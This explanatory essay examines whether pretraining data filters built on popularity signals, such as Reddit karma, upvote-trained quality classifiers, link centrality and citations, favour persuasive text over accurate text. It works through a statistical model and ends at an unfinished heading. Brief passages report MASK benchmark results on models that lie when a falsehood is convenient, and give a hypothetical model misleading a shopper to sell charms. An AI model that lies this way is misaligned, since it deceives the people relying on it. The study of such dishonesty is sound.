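# Do popularity-based data filters favour persuasive text over true text?

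## What is a popularity-based filter, and why compare it with citation counts?

A popularity-based filter selects training text for a language model by how people have reacted to that text. The best-known early example comes from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Its builders followed links posted on Reddit and kept a linked page only if the link had earned at least 3 karma, Reddit's score for a post or comment, which is roughly its upvotes minus its downvotes. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues took the threshold as a sign that other users had found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny".

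That list does not include accuracy. An educational page probably gets more facts right than the average page, but a funny page may not, and some pages are interesting because they are wrong. The researchers offered the rule as a heuristic and a starting point, not as a fact-check. But a language model learns from whatever text the rule lets through, and developers also use links between sites and resemblance to upvoted text to select training data. If readers reward what convinces or pleases them, such filters could favour persuasive text over true text and make models less truthful, or less honest, than they would otherwise have been.

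### Why builders filter, and why they borrow readers' votes

Language models learn in stages. In pretraining, the first stage and often the costliest, the builder runs a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, through the model, which learns to predict each word from the words before it. In symbols, the model gives a text $x$ of $n$ words the probability

$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1}),$$

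where $s_i$ is the $i$-th word, and training adjusts the model so that the documents in the corpus come out as probable as possible. No term in the formula stands for truth. A false sentence in the corpus pulls on the model in the same way as a true one, so a great deal depends on which documents get in. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that the choice of pretraining text greatly affects both what a system can do and how it tends to behave.

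The usual raw material is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) estimates that it held around 250 billion pages in late 2023, with another 3 to 5 billion added every month. Much of this is menus, error messages and other junk. In one large corpus, the most common 13-word sequences were repeated characters; a string of dashes, for example, appeared 11 million times. Radford and colleagues judged that sorting the pages by hand would be "exceptionally expensive". One reader spending ten seconds on each page would need about 79,000 years. Reddit's users had already done some of the sorting for free.

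Albalak and colleagues break every data filter into two parts. A utility function gives each document a number, and a selection mechanism uses that number to decide whether to keep the document, drop it, or repeat it a certain number of times. A crude filter might count words and drop any page with fewer than fifty. In GPT-2's filter, the number was karma and the selection mechanism was a cut-off at 3. That filter is popularity-based because its number comes from other people's reactions, not from the page itself. Any count of such reactions is a popularity signal, including votes, shares, links and citations.

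A filter can also depend on popularity indirectly. A quality classifier is a model that scores a document by its resemblance to a reference set that someone has labelled as good. If votes picked the reference set, as they did for part of the one used for GPT-3, the classifier learns to score pages higher when they resemble upvoted ones, even if nobody has voted on them. It therefore also counts as a popularity-based filter. Albalak and colleagues acknowledge that "high-quality" has no settled definition, and that it commonly means text that a person wrote and probably edited.

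Builders can have a filter score factual accuracy directly, but some don't. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), which reports on a model with a corpus of 20.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), includes factual accuracy in the scores its filter gives every web document. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a filter with nine scores: writing, coherence, completeness, logic, safety, knowledge, educational value, helpfulness and reasoning. The knowledge score may catch some factual errors, but none of the nine is specifically for accuracy. In both filters, a model scores each page by examining it, so neither set of scores is a popularity signal.

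These choices matter because filters discard so much text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, note that DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered corpus, keeps about 1% of Common Crawl. Developers accept this because it reduces the computation needed for training. According to the survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 64% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, with 40% less computation than the previous best. But some of the discarded text is good. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how a common set of filtering rules, at its usual settings, removed substantial amounts of high-quality technical writing.

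### Persuasive, accurate, truthful, honest

A lively page claiming that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, with a few testimonies, might win plenty of readers. Such a page is persuasive but inaccurate. Persuasiveness is a text's power to win belief, approval or attention, whether or not the text is true. Accuracy is how far a text's factual claims are correct. A text can have both qualities, and a clear explanation that lays out its evidence can be persuasive largely because it is right. If most popular pages were like that, a popularity-based filter would also be an easy way to select for accuracy.

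Truthfulness and honesty describe models. Truthfulness is how far a model's statements match the world, and honesty is how far they match what the model itself represents as true. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, write the ideal cases as implications that hold for every statement $S$, and add a third property, being undeluded, for beliefs:

$$\text{Truthful: } \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)$$
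$$\text{Honest: } \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S)$$
$$\text{Undeluded: } \text{believes}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)$$

The broken mirror is their example of a common misconception that GPT-3 would imitate. A model that has learned the myth and sincerely repeats it is untruthful but not dishonest. A model is both untruthful and dishonest if it answers a neutral question about mirrors correctly, but tells a shopper that broken ones are dangerous to sell lucky charms.

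The three lines imply that a system that is both honest and undeluded is truthful, so an honest model can state falsehoods only if it has false beliefs. If a popularity-based filter leaves a corpus full of popular myths, a model trained on it can easily acquire false beliefs and become less truthful. But the myths give the model no obvious reason to state what it represents as false. Dishonesty could more plausibly arise in post-training, the later stage in which, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, developers may use human feedback to reward the outputs that people prefer. They often do this through a preference model, which predicts which of two answers people would choose. This also selects for popularity, but later in training and probably with a different effect.

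All this assumes that a model has beliefs, which is open to dispute; Evans and colleagues thought it unclear for systems like GPT-3. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use a working definition: a model's belief is the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing pushes it to lie, provided that its answers to related questions agree. Their test then puts the model in a situation where a falsehood would be convenient, and counts a lie whenever its statement contradicts its belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation had more correct beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest (−0.60). The models are now old, but the result shows that correctness of belief and honesty are distinct in measurement as well as in definition. Ren and colleagues use "accuracy" for the correctness of a model's beliefs, which is different from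 the accuracy of a text.

### Citations as votes

The comparison between web links and journal citations dates back to Google's beginnings. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998), which set out a way of ranking web pages and described an early version of the search engine, started from the idea of treating every link like an academic citation. The ranking was meant to capture the "human interest and attention" that pages receive, which is much closer to persuasiveness than to accuracy.

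A citation is also a popularity vote on a text. Each author who cites a paper adds one to its count, and research managers often treat the count as a mark of merit. People who study science have argued for decades about whether they should. Some held that citation counts agree with nearly every careful measure of quality. Others settled for the more modest claim that the counts track impact, meaning a paper's influence on the work around it, rather than the quality of its research. The field has also named some of the ways popularity can mislead. The Matthew effect is the tendency of people who are already recognised to receive more recognition than others get for equal work. Strategic citation is citing a work to win over readers, reviewers or editors rather than because it supports the claim. Both could plausibly have counterparts on a voting site.

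Science also has a later check on who was right, which Reddit mostly lacks. Researchers can replicate a study, which means repeating it to see whether its result appears again. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) retested 274 published claims and found the original pattern in 151 of them. A failed replication doesn't prove the original claim false, since the repeat can also go wrong. But the outcome doesn't depend on how many people admired the paper, so we can use it to compare popularity with something close to truth.

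The likeness between citations and votes has serious limits. Citers are mostly experts who write under their own names about work in their own field. Voters are mostly anonymous, and a vote takes one click. In *Consumers and Curators*, Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017) logged the activity of 309 Reddit users for a year and found that they voted on 73% of posts without first opening either the content or the comments. Nearly a third of the voters looked first less than a fifth of the time. The participants were volunteers, and some may have already read an article elsewhere, so 73% is a rough figure for Reddit as a whole. Still, GPT-2's threshold counted this kind of vote. These differences suggest that citations should follow truth better than votes do, so if citations follow it poorly, votes probably do too.

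That inference is weaker than it looks, though. People may cite a paper to please a reviewer, whereas voters have little to gain from any one vote. Academic papers have also usually passed review before anyone cites them, so they are similar in quality. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* pointed out that web pages vary much more. Among raw web pages, even careless votes might separate prose from gibberish and so raise average accuracy, which citations have little chance to do. Link counts are also easier to inflate than citation counts, because a simple program can create huge numbers of pages that link to any site its owner chooses. Research on citations can show whether and how popularity diverges from truth among careful readers, but it can't show how large the gap is on Reddit.

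### Splitting the question

The worry about popularity-based filters contains three questions, and a different body of evidence answers each.

*Does popularity track accuracy?* This question is about people and can be answered without a language model. The relevant evidence includes the long record of research on citations and studies of what people upvote, share and link to.

Even if popularity and accuracy diverge among readers, a filter based on popularity may not carry that bias into a corpus. A threshold of 3 karma is low, and might remove spam while leaving the mix of decent pages roughly unchanged. A quality classifier trained on upvoted pages might learn only their vocabulary and layout, or it might learn what made them persuasive and apply that to billions of documents. Reasoning from citations can't show which of these happens, so someone has to measure what the filters keep and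 drop.

Models may be less sensitive to low-quality training data than one would guess. Mohri and colleagues found that large enough models, given enough training, did better on a sample of unfiltered Common Crawl than on any of five filtered versions of it, and even gained from extra documents whose words were in random order. But their largest model had 7 billion parameters, and their main measure was how well a model predicted other text, which does not separate true sentences from false ones. They also warn that non-factual content that looks identical to high-quality writing could do harm, which is the case that matters most for persuasive text. They report that they did not find large amounts of such content in Common Crawl, but convincing falsehoods would be hard to spot.

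## How do votes, links and citations enter a training corpus?

Radford and colleagues built WebText, GPT-2's training corpus, from web pages whose Reddit links had received at least 3 karma. About 45 million links met this threshold. The version they trained on stopped at December 2017. They extracted the text of the linked pages, removed duplicates, and excluded Wikipedia because many other datasets use it and the overlap could have complicated their tests. Slightly more than 8 million documents remained.

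Reddit karma determined only whether a page entered WebText. A page with 3 points, the minimum, and a page with 30,000 were each included once, so they had equal weight. Users voted on the Reddit post rather than the page it linked to, and the volunteers in Glenski and colleagues' study often voted without opening the page. OpenWebText, a public re-creation of WebText, also relied on votes.

### Thresholds on comments and code

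In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) applied a similar threshold to what people write on Reddit itself. Dolma is an open corpus of 3 trillion tokens. For its social media portion, they started from 378 million Reddit posts and comments and removed every comment with a score (upvotes minus downvotes) below 3. They explained that low scores are more common for comments deep in a thread and for content likely to set off emotional arguments. Neither reason concerns accuracy, and a careful correction deep in a thread may be removed because few people scroll far enough to vote on it.

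The rule covers a small part of Dolma, since Reddit text makes up only about 3% of the corpus and the builders describe no vote threshold for the posts that open threads. They judged these posts to be better than comments on the whole. The Common Crawl pages, about four-fifths of the corpus, went through language, quality and toxicity filters that used no popularity signal.

On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, users can give a project a star, and Dolma's builders dropped projects with few or no stars. Models trained on the filtered code did better than models trained on code filtered with an older set of rules, but Soldaini and colleagues tested the new rules together, so the star rule may have contributed nothing. *Beam Model Technical Report*, on a model that the company Reflection released in November 2026, describes a milder use of stars. When the same file turns up in several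 projects, the builders keep the copy from the project with more stars and forks (copies that other users have made to work on). Since the files are identical, this choice can't affect the contents of the file they keep.

### Teaching a classifier from upvoted text

Most web pages have no votes, so a builder who wants to use votes to filter Common Crawl needs a quality classifier. OpenAI used one for GPT-3 (2020). *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the classifier's examples of good text were WebText-like pages, Wikipedia and books. Of these, only the WebText-like pages had been selected by votes.

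Li and colleagues then looked for better examples by comparing several sets in DCLM, a testbed they built in which only the training data changes. For each set, they trained a classifier, used it to filter the same pool of web text, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on what was left. The scores below are averages over 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is the score expected from random guessing.

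| Good examples for the classifier | Model's average score |
|---|---|
| Upvoted ELI5 answers and OpenHermes 2.5 | 41.0 |
| Approximation of the GPT-3 mix | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| OpenWebText2 (pages from upvoted links) | 34.7 |

The winning set became the basis of the DCLM-Baseline corpus. Upvoted text came both first and last in this comparison, so the scores are weak evidence about whether votes helped. The winning set also differs from the others in format, because it consists of questions and instructions with their answers.

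Half of its 200,000 good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions paired with responses. The other half came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. For each question, the builders took the answer with the highest karma, or the longest of these if several tied. They used a thread only if the question had a score of at least 0, the best answer had a score of at least 5, and there were at least 3 comments. For contrast, they drew 200,000 documents at random from web text that had already been through basic cleaning. These are ordinary pages that weren't chosen for poor quality, and some are presumably excellent.

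The classifier itself is simple. It uses fastText, a program for sorting text quickly, which breaks a document $d$ into $n$ features: every word, and every pair of neighbouring words. With two classes, the calculation comes down to one weight $a_f$ for each feature $f$. Features that are typical of the good examples tend to get positive weights, and features typical of ordinary pages negative ones. The score is the average weight, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1:

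$$P(\text{good}\mid d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\bar a}},\qquad \bar a=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_{f_i}$$

Adding word pairs to single words raised the trained model's average score from 40.0 to 41.0. Even with pairs, the classifier captures very little of a text's meaning. "The sun orbits the earth" and "the earth orbits the sun" contain the same words and share three of their four word pairs, so only "sun orbits" and "earth orbits" can make their scores differ.

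Li and colleagues scored every document in the pool and kept the top 10%. Keeping 15% or 20% gave slightly worse models (39.8 and 38.7). Because the cut is relative, the same page could pass in a pool full of advertisements and fail in a pool full of textbooks.

### From one vote to an unrelated page

In an invented example, someone asks ELI5 why bread rises. One answer explains that yeast ferments sugar and the carbon dioxide stretches the dough. Another begins "Basically, think of yeast as tiny animals that eat sugar and burp". Both have 4 points, and a third answer has 1. The DCLM rules exclude this thread because no answer has reached 5 points.

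Then one reader upvotes the second answer. It now has 5 points and leads the thread, so the question and that answer become a good example, and the other two answers drop out. If the reader had upvoted the first answer, its wording would have gone in instead. (Yeast is a fungus, not an animal, but nothing in the procedure checks that.)

During training, the program predicts a score for the new example and then adjusts the weights to push the score towards 1. Suppose that the example has 100 features, that its score is 0.6 at that moment, and that the step size is 0.1. In a simplified version of the procedure, each feature that occurs once gains

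$$0.1\times\frac{1-0.6}{100}=0.0004.$$

They include "basically" and "think of". An example uses two web pages about mortgages, a chatty guide and a bank's legal notice, each reduced to four features.

| Chatty guide | Weight | Legal notice | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| think of | 2.0 | pursuant to | −1.0 |
| basically | 1.5 | shall | −0.7 |
| interest | 0.0 | interest | 0.0 |
| rates | −0.3 | rates | −0.3 |
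| **Average** | **0.8** | **Average** | **−0.5** |
| **Score** | **0.69** | **Score** | **0.38** |

If the cutoff for the top tenth of the pool is 0.60, the filter keeps the guide and drops the notice, although nobody on Reddit has voted on either page or on anything about mortgages. The single vote on the yeast answer raised the guide's score by only about 0.00004. But a weight like 2.0 would come from many thousands of examples, and about half of the good examples are from threads where the answer was chosen by votes.

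In this example, the votes may have only a weak effect on the filter. The classifier learns to distinguish upvoted ELI5 answers from random web pages. Its training data includes no ELI5 answers that readers ignored or voted down, so it can't directly learn what separates popular answers from unpopular ones. It could simply learn to recognise questions followed by friendly explanations, in which case randomly chosen ELI5 answers would work almost as well as upvoted ones. But if upvoted answers share a style that other ELI5 answers lack, the classifier will still learn some of that style, because they are its only ELI5 examples.

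Several results suggest that format strongly affects the scores. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined a classifier built from the same ingredients and found odd scores, which it tentatively attributes to news-style writing being common in the ordinary set but largely absent from the good one. In an experiment described in *Gaperon* (2025), researchers hid questions from standard AI tests in a large web corpus. The DCLM classifier put all the samples from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, in the top 5%. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, found that the DCLM classifier kept too little text about code. These results don't settle whether the filter favours accurate text, which would take a different kind of test.

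### Current practice

Olmo 3, a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI described in December 2025, goes further than DCLM by using the classifier's score to set how often the model reads a page. Its developers kept ELI5 and OpenHermes among the classifier's good examples and added two collections of chatbot conversations. They sorted 9.7 billion web pages into 24 topics, such as politics or science and technology, and ranked the pages within each topic by score. They then divided each ranking into 20 tiers and set how many times to repeat the pages in each tier.

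If $r(q)$ is the number of times a page at rank $q$ goes in, where $q$ runs from 0 for the worst page to 1 for the best, a topic with $T$ tokens of text contributes

$$T\int_0^1 r(q)\,dq$$

tokens to the corpus. The builders capped $r$ at 7. In a curve they give as an illustration, the bottom 40% of pages are missing and the top 5% appear seven times. If everything in between went in exactly once, the top twentieth of the pages would fill 35/90, or about 39%, of the topic's training text. The actual share varies, because the curves rise gradually and each topic has its own. In the mortgage example, the chatty guide might go in seven times and the legal notice not at all.

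This gives the score much more influence than karma had in WebText, where every accepted page counted once. Web pages make up 76% of the 5.9 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's main pretraining mix. The builders also removed duplicates beforehand, although they considered the number of copies of a page a weak sign of its quality. Copying is another form of popularity, and without deduplication a widely copied page would have appeared in the corpus many times whatever its score.

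Other builders use the existing DCLM classifier. *GneissWeb* (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM corpus of about 10 trillion tokens, whose filtering combines the DCLM classifier with a second one trained on synthetic textbooks, stories and other text, and on pages that a language model had rated as educational. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) also pairs a DCLM-based classifier with one for educational value, because the two pick such different pages. Of the 1,000 web domains that each selects most, only 368 are the same. A later builder can inherit the influence of the votes without running either classifier. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) reports taking about 4.28 trillion tokens of web text directly from Nemotron-CC. The small models in *IMU-1* (2026) were trained partly on DCLM text, whose pages had to resemble the ELI5 and OpenHermes examples and then pass a second filter for educational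 value.

*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) tests versions of the DCLM classifier on other languages, which could let votes on English ELI5 answers help rank pages in those languages too.

Some builders have moved away from the DCLM classifier. Reflection's team tested it for Beam on a small set of difficult, hand-picked pages that they had labelled good or bad. It scored a good page above a bad one about 65% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They then trained their own classifier on several hundred thousand documents labelled by an AI judge, and it reached 91%. *Beam Model Technical Report* also found that training on text selected by the DCLM classifier took about 1.35 times as much computation to predict general web text as well as training on the new classifier's selection. The team repeated the best pages, as Olmo 3 does,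 but capped the repetition at about two copies. Apart from the rule for duplicate code files, the report describes no obvious popularity signal in how the team chose web pages and code.

FineWeb-Edu is the best-known filter of this kind. Its builders had Llama 3, a language model from Meta, rate 450,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a smaller model to imitate the ratings (*EngGPT2*, 2026). The filter does not use votes, shares or links. Llama 3 itself learned from web text, so its ratings could reflect popular taste indirectly, but the connection is much less direct than the one between ELI5 votes and DCLM scores. Comparing the two filters could therefore help test whether upvoted examples make the DCLM classifier favour persuasive text. If they do, FineWeb-Edu should favour such text less.

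These examples all come from builders who publish their methods, but leading laboratories do not publish their filters. Soldaini and colleagues noted in 2024 that the makers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude had disclosed little or nothing about their training data. Emami Gohari and colleagues found in 2025 that the data for Llama 3 was still inaccessible and that information on how Meta had prepared it was limited. OpenAI used Reddit votes to help choose text for GPT-2 and GPT-3, but outsiders can't tell whether the strongest current models learn from text that votes helped to choose.

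### Links and the crawl

Links do their work earlier, before any of these filters run. Common Crawl can't fetch the whole web, so it has to choose which hosts to visit (a host is a site address such as en.wikipedia.org) and how many pages to take from each. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, writing from the Common Crawl Foundation, says that it decides mainly by harmonic centrality, which measures how few clicks separate a host from the rest of the web:

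$$H(x)=\sum_{y\neq x}\frac{1}{d(y,x)}$$

Here $d(y,x)$ is the smallest number of links that lead from host $y$ to host $x$. A host that links to $x$ directly adds 1, a host two links away adds ½, and a host with no route to $x$ adds nothing. If three hosts link to a small bakery's site and four more link to those three, the bakery has a harmonic centrality of 3 + 4 × ½ = 5.

PageRank, the measure behind the early Google, treats links more like votes of unequal weight. Imagine a reader who follows links at random and sometimes jumps to a random host instead. A host's PageRank is the share of time that the reader spends there:

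$$PR(x)=\frac{1-\alpha}{N}+\alpha\sum_{y\to x}\frac{PR(y)}{L(y)}$$

The sum runs over the hosts $y$ that link to $x$. $N$ is the number of hosts, $\alpha$ is the chance that the reader follows a link (often 0.85), and $L(y)$ is the number of hosts that $y$ links to. A link from a prominent host therefore counts for more, but a host that links to a thousand others passes only a thousandth of its influence to each. Under harmonic centrality, each of the thousand would gain a full point.

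A page that Common Crawl never fetches can't enter a corpus built from its crawls. Fetching pages from the most central hosts in the link graph first seems to have only a modest effect on quality, though. Ostendorff simulated a crawler that could fetch only a tenth of the pages in a sample. Visiting the most central hosts first brought in between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as visiting hosts at random, depending on which of ten classifiers scored them. A crawler given every host's quality in advance would have found 4 to 8 times as many. In a real crawl from early 2024, the share of a host's pages that Common Crawl had fetched was almost unrelated to their quality (a rank correlation of −0.08), partly because it had already fetched nearly every page it had discovered on most hosts.

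Ostendorff's data also allow a comparison between links and votes. Among English-language hosts, the rank correlation between harmonic centrality and the DCLM score was only +0.064. Heavily linked sites were thus only slightly more likely than others to resemble the DCLM examples, so a bias in one signal need not appear in the other. Across all languages the correlation was slightly negative, partly because the classifier gave non-English hosts a median score of 0.29 and English hosts 0.0005.

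After collecting pages, builders make little use of links. Ostendorff reports that filters in production pipelines use only a page's text, except for lists of blocked domains and corpora built from social media links, such as WebText. Li and colleagues tried PageRank as a filter for DCLM but abandoned it.

### Citations

No documented corpus appears to select scientific papers by citation count, so the research on citation counts doesn't describe a filter that anyone is known to use. Dolma includes about 40 million open-access papers taken from an existing collection without further filtering. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute crawled academic sites and paper repositories, gathered 238 million PDF files, and reduced them to 108 million by removing duplicates, spam, files in other languages, files with private information, and files that were mostly tables or numbers. None of these steps used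 citation counts.

The closest thing to a citation filter is a classifier used to build RedPajama, an open imitation of the data behind Meta's first Llama model. Emami Gohari and colleagues describe it as identifying pages similar to Wikipedia articles or to the references in them. The number of citations plays no part, because a page that Wikipedia cites once can serve just as well as an example of a good page as one it cites a thousand times. Wikipedia's editors are also supposed to cite a page because it supports a particular statement, which is a stricter standard than most people apply when they upvote.

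## When does selecting for popularity lower accuracy?

A filter can favour persuasive text without making a corpus less accurate. It can even raise accuracy if readers give some credit for getting things right. A small statistical model illustrates what determines the effect on accuracy. Its numbers are invented and don't come from any real filter.

### A model of popularity

Give every text an accuracy $T$ and a persuasiveness $R$. Each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a text with $T=1$ is more accurate than about 84% of the pool. The correlation between the two is $r$. If $r$ is positive, accurate texts tend to be persuasive as well, and if it is negative, they tend to be less persuasive than inaccurate ones. Popularity is then

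$$S = aT + bR + \text{luck}.$$

The weights $a$ and $b$ are how much accuracy and persuasiveness add to popularity. Luck covers everything else, such as what time someone posted a link. It is unrelated to $T$ and $R$ and varies just enough to give $S$ a variance of 1.

The filter keeps the texts with the highest $S$. Accuracy is connected to popularity directly, through $a$, and indirectly, because it goes along with persuasiveness to the degree $r$, which readers reward with weight $b$. The covariance of $T$ and $S$ is therefore $a+br$. Since both have variance 1, this is also the slope of the line between them, and texts with popularity $s$ have a mean accuracy of $(a+br)s$. Averaging over the texts that the filter keeps gives

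$$\text{change in accuracy}=(a+br)\,m,\qquad \text{change in persuasiveness}=(b+ar)\,m,$$

where $m$ is the mean of $S$ among the kept texts. Plant and animal breeders use the same quantity to predict how much a trait will improve if they breed only from the best. They call it the selection intensity, and *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection* gives it as the height of the bell curve at the cut-off divided by the share kept. For the top 10%, that is 0.1755 / 0.1 = 1.755. For the top half, it is 0.80.

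### Three cases

Suppose persuasiveness counts three times as much as accuracy ($a=0.2$, $b=0.6$) and the filter keeps the top 10%. The table also includes a case in which readers ignore accuracy. Changes are in standard deviations.

| Case | $a$ | $b$ | $r$ | Accuracy | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and persuasiveness unrelated | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | +0.35 | +1.05 |
| Accuracy and persuasiveness opposed | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.18 | +0.88 |
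| Readers ignore accuracy | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | +1.05 |

When persuasiveness and accuracy are unrelated, the filter strongly favours persuasive text but still improves accuracy. About 64% of the kept texts are more accurate than the pool's average, compared with half before filtering. Selecting directly for accuracy would have raised accuracy by 1.755, so selecting for popularity achieves only a fifth of the possible gain.

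When accuracy and persuasiveness are opposed, readers still give accuracy the same weight, but most of the votes go to persuasive texts, which tend to be wrong. Here the direct gain in accuracy of 0.2 is smaller than the indirect loss of 0.3, and only about 43% of the kept texts are more accurate than the pool's average. Selecting for popularity lowers accuracy when $r < -a/b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the weights readers give to accuracy and persuasiveness, and $r$ is the correlation between the two. With these weights, the threshold is −1/3.

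"This filter favours persuasion more than truth" and "this filter lowers truth" are therefore different claims. Persuasiveness gains more than accuracy by $(b-a)(1-r)m$, which is positive whenever $b$ is larger than $a$, so evidence about what readers reward is enough to establish the first claim. The second claim also depends on $r$, and someone has to measure that in the pool before the filter runs. An experiment might show that voters care far more about style than about facts, and we still wouldn't know whether their votes make a corpus less accurate. (If voters actively punished accuracy, $a$ would be negative and accuracy could fall even with $r$ at 0.)

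For a language model, the share of wrong text may matter more than the average. Mohri and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which a large, well-trained model gives each answer a probability equal to that answer's share of the relevant training text. If the right answer starts with a share $P$, and the filter keeps wrong texts $q$ times as often as right ones, the new share is

$$P'=\frac{P}{P+(1-P)\,q}.$$

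The filter helps only if $q$ is below 1. We can apply this to the cases above by counting the least accurate tenth of the pool as wrong. When accuracy and persuasiveness are unrelated, the filter keeps 4.8% of the wrong texts and 10.6% of the right texts, so $q$ is about 0.46 and the share of right texts rises from 90% to 95%. When the two are opposed, it keeps 13.3% of the wrong texts and 9.6% of the right texts, so $q$ is about 1.4 and the share of right texts falls to 87%.

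The loss of accuracy also depends on how common wrong text was before filtering. Mohri and colleagues searched part of Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions and had a language model judge them. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. A filter with a $q$ of 1.4 would lower the share of these pages that are right from 94% to 91%. On a question where right and wrong pages are equally common, it would lower the share from 50% to 42%. Exam questions probably understate the problem, since few people write persuasive falsehoods about exam topics such as the orbits of moons.

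### Selecting on a sum

Filtering also changes how accuracy and persuasiveness are related. When they start out unrelated, their correlation among the kept texts is about −0.12. A text needs a high total to be kept, so one with low accuracy usually needs more persuasiveness or luck to compensate.

The same quantities determine the size of the effect. Keeping the top 10% of texts by $S$ removes about 83% of the variance in $S$, which changes the covariance of $T$ and $R$ from 0 to −0.2 × 0.6 × 0.83, or −0.10. Dividing by the standard deviations among the kept texts (0.98 for accuracy and 0.84 for persuasiveness) gives a correlation of −0.12.

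A program by McElreath (2017) simulates 500 papers whose rigour and innovativeness correlate at +0.25, then accepts the 10% with the highest sum of the two. With equal weights and no luck in the score, the expected correlation among accepted papers is about −0.56. Luck would weaken this negative correlation. *The Haunted DAG & The Causal Terror*, a chapter of the textbook *Statistical Rethinking*, uses this reasoning to explain why newsworthy studies might seem less trustworthy. Reviewers can produce this pattern just by valuing both qualities, even if none of them relaxes the standard for an exciting result.

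If accuracy and persuasiveness were unrelated in the pool, an auditor who looked only at the finished corpus would still find that the more persuasive texts were slightly less accurate. The auditor might conclude that the filter had done harm, although it had raised accuracy by 0.35. Only a comparison with the discarded text would show this gain.

When filters are applied in sequence, one can lower $r$ enough that the next reduces accuracy. Among McElreath's accepted papers, $r$ is −0.56, already below the −1/3 at which the effect on accuracy turns negative. If readers then cited these papers with weights of 0.2 for rigour and 0.6 for innovativeness, the most cited would tend to be less rigorous than the average accepted paper, though still far more rigorous than the average submission. Most cited papers have already passed review, so a finding that citations go to weaker papers might not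 apply to votes on raw web pages, even if voters and citers had identical tastes.

### Mild and severe thresholds

In this model, a stricter threshold makes the effect larger but never reverses it.

| Share kept | $m$ | Accuracy, unrelated | Accuracy, opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 80% | 0.35 | +0.07 | −0.03 |
| Top 50% | 0.80 | +0.16 | −0.08 |
| Top 10% | 1.755 | +0.35 | −0.18 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | +0.53 | −0.27 |

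A mild threshold therefore does little harm even when the signal is bad. The formulas also apply to filters that repeat pages, if $m$ is an average that counts each page as often as it appears. The illustrative Olmo 3 curve, which drops the bottom 40% and repeats the top 5% seven times, gives an $m$ of about 1.12, which is roughly as severe as keeping the top third.

Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, rebuilt a GPT-3-style filter using a classifier trained to distinguish between raw Common Crawl text and pages linked in upvoted Reddit posts. He trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on equal amounts of text from versions of the filter that discarded between 41% and 93% of documents. As the filter became stricter, average scores on 13 tasks rose and then fell. These scores measure the models' abilities rather than the accuracy of the text, but a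 second test is more closely related to accuracy. It measured the share of kept text that resembled medical abstracts, which are presumably more accurate than most web pages. That share dropped under severe filtering but not under mild filtering.

Gao blames Goodhart's law, usually put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which this can happen:

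- **Regressional:** the measure is the goal plus noise, so selecting on it also selects noise.
- **Extremal:** the measure and the goal are related differently at extreme values.
- **Causal:** someone acts on the measure in a way that breaks its connection with the goal.
- **Adversarial:** other people exploit the measure for their own ends, as when a site buys votes.

Gao suspects the regressional kind, which is the closest match to the model here. But when the noise is normal and unrelated to the goal, regressional selection only makes the goal improve more slowly than the measure, so it can't by itself explain why his scores fell. The loss of whole kinds of writing, which his second test detected, seems a better explanation.

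Noise that is related to the goal is more dangerous. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proves that, even with such noise, stricter selection still raises the goal if everything is normally distributed and the goal varies more than the noise. Popularity may be far from meeting the condition on variance. With $a=0.2$, accuracy directly contributes only 4% of the variance in $S$, so a negative $r$ could easily make stricter selection lower accuracy.

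The bell curve may also be the wrong assumption, since a few posts get vastly more votes than the rest. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that when noise produces extreme values often enough, pushing the measure higher can eventually make the goal worse. For example, suppose that one text in a thousand goes viral by chance and outranks all the others, which follow the case where accuracy and persuasiveness are unrelated. Keeping the top 10% still raises accuracy by 0.35, and keeping the top 1% raises it by 0.49. But the top 0.1% consists entirely of viral texts, whose accuracy is average, so the gain disappears. A builder who wanted accurate text would do better with a moderate threshold than by keeping only the most popular texts.

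### When a classifier replaces the votes

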